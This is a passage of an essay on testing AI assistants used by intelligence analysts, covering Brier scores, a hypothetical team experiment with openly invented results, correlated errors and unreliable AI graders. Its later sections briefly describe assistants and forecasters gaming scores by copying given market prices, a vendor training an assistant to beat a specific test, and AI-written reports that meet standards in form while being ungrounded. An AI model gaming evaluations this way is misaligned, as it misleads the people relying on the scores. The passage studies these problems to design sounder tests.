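Researchers scored intelligence analysts' probability judgments in 2018 without AI, and forecasting tournaments have long done the same. The Cipher Brief's essay on replacing the intelligence cycle therefore overstates what is new when it says that AI makes analytic accuracy measurable "for the first time in history". AI can make it much easier to record judgments and the reasons for them, which agencies have rarely done systematically. The essay later states that its system doesn't inherently make analysts more accurate, and that the scores can be trusted only if nobody revises a judgment afterwards.

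On standard forecasting questions, AI systems are now about as good as the best people. In October 2025, the best model still trailed superforecasters (people with exceptional records), with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically level with them by July 2026, though its human forecasts date from 2024. In a more recent contest with current human forecasts, ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI systems finished almost exactly level (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

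Intelligence questions are often less standard. A minister may ask how a neighbour would respond if the missile were deployed. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. On ordinary questions, AI is strong enough that an analyst's score may partly reflect the assistant's ability. If analysts with an assistant score 0.15 and the assistant alone scores 0.15, the analysts may have added nothing. Every test should therefore include the assistant's own answers.

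### An experiment on whole teams

An assistant could pass every one of these tests and still make a team's judgments too similar. Finding out takes an experiment. An agency might assign 90 analysts at random to three equal groups:

- no AI, only ordinary search
- AI from the start
- AI only after saving a first probability and a list of sources, which the analyst may then revise

Both AI groups use the same assistant. All analysts work alone on the same 40 questions, with the same time limit. Some questions come with invented files, and others concern real events that haven't happened yet.

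Because the analysts don't confer, the agency can later combine their answers into groups of any size to test whether an assistant helps a desk of three but harms a panel of 30. Li and colleagues combined answers this way when they compared scientists with AI models, drawing 1,000 random groups of each size.

The agency then compares individual accuracy, the accuracy of each group's average forecast, the overlap in errors and the effective number of sources across the team. It should measure the overlap separately for events that happened and events that didn't, to remove the effect of the shared outcome.

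AI can improve individual analysts' forecasts without improving the group's. For example, four analysts without AI put the chance of a deployment at 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, and the deployment happens. Their average Brier score is 0.21, while their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16. With AI, they say 65%, 60%, 60% and 55%. Their average individual score improves to about 0.16, but their average forecast is still 60% and scores 0.16.

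Across all 40 questions, the invented results might look like this:

| Measure | No AI | AI from the start | AI after a first judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual Brier score | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Diversity of forecasts | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Brier score of the group's average | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Correlation of errors, apart from the outcome | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Effective number of sources across the team | 14 | 6 | 15 |

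By Page's identity, the group's score equals the individual score minus diversity, and lower scores are better. Using AI from the start improved the individual score by 0.04 but cut diversity by 0.05, so the group's score got worse by 0.01. If the assistant alone scored 0.17, these 30 analysts together did no better.

An agency that scores analysts one at a time would have them use AI from the start. If it pools their forecasts, it should have them make a first judgment before using AI, even though analysts who did this scored slightly worse individually.

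Forty questions might not be enough to establish this. If the change in a score varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the average change is about 0.016. The individual gain of 0.04 would then be statistically significant, but the group's loss of 0.01 could easily be chance, and the agency would need nearly 800 questions to detect it reliably. Recruiting more analysts wouldn't solve this, because an error they all share doesn't average out. The fall in diversity is easier to measure. It doesn't depend on outcomes, so the agency could calculate it on the day the forecasts came in and see how much of the individual gain the group would lose.

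Experiments with groups of AI models suggest that the overlap in errors deserves this attention. In Wilson's contest, a team of all 274 AI systems did much worse against the professionals than the top ten, scoring −12.08 instead of −0.26 on a scale where 0 is a tie. Pooling many forecasters doesn't help if most of them are weak. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found that adding more leading models also had limited value, because many of them made closely correlated forecasts. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a program learned how much weight to give each model. The weights correlated with the independence of a model's errors (0.48) but hardly at all with its accuracy.

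Those groups contained no people, so they can't show how analysts would respond to a shared assistant. They do support a recommendation in the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) that tests of several AI agents report how much the agents' evidence overlaps as well as how much their models differ. The same reporting would suit tests of analyst teams.

### Known cases, gaming and unreliable graders

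Famous failures make poor test cases because their outcomes are in the model's training data. For example, a model given the 2002 reports on Iraq has already been trained on text saying that nobody found the weapons. Changing the names and dates helps, but the model may still match the file to the real case. To check for this, the examiner can ask the model to name the real case, or to answer without seeing the file, and discard the case if the model does better than chance. The examiner can also rewrite the decisive reports so that the opposite answer becomes correct. A model that relies on its training data instead of the file will then give the wrong answer.

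HypoArena's builders used one AI agent to strip conclusions from finished documents and another to look for leaks of those conclusions. Zhong and colleagues report that human experts approved 92% of 60 sampled cases on every criterion. An agency could use the same procedure on its own old files, which models are unlikely to have seen.

Invented cases avoid the problem if they are new. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) used three fictional exercises from analyst training and competitions. One, Atlantic Storm, hides a plot in 111 reports, of which 46 are irrelevant. Models at the time mostly summarised the reports without uncovering the plot. Today's models are far better, but the exercises are well known, so a good result now might come from memorisation.

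Assistants and analysts can also game the scores. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for some questions, and copying it is an easy way to score well. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, reports that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten the price they were given. Examiners should hide such prices or score only the improvement on them. They should also assign the questions, because analysts who choose their own can pick easy ones, even though ICD 203 tells them not to avoid difficult judgments. A vendor that knows about the copy test could train its assistant to distrust all agreement, which is another reason to include the version with truly independent reports.

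Scores may reward reports for meeting the standards in form even when they are wrong. The Cipher Brief's essay on reforming tradecraft warns that the standards could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". AI could add to this problem. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) found that AI-written crisis reports named the body that issued the information less often than professionals' reports did, in all 12 combinations of event and AI judge. The AI-written reports also reproduced few of the official figures.

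Agencies should report scores for form and accuracy separately, because an average would let a tidy layout make up for wrong answers. They should still score form, because outcomes can take years to emerge and even a well-reasoned 80% forecast will be wrong one time in five.

The hardest problem is that an AI grader may share the drafter's errors. Yousuf and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 rate work from models that included GPT-4 itself. Hidden answers reduce the risk because the grader only has to check whether a draft contains a particular fact. When the grading is more open-ended, the agency should test the grader as well.

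The agency could test the grader on 50 flawed drafts, 25 with errors that people inserted and 25 with errors that the drafting model made. If the grader caught 23 of the inserted errors and 14 of the model's own, its overall rate of 74% would hide its weakness on the model's own errors, which are the most important to catch. People should then check that model's drafts until the agency finds a better grader.
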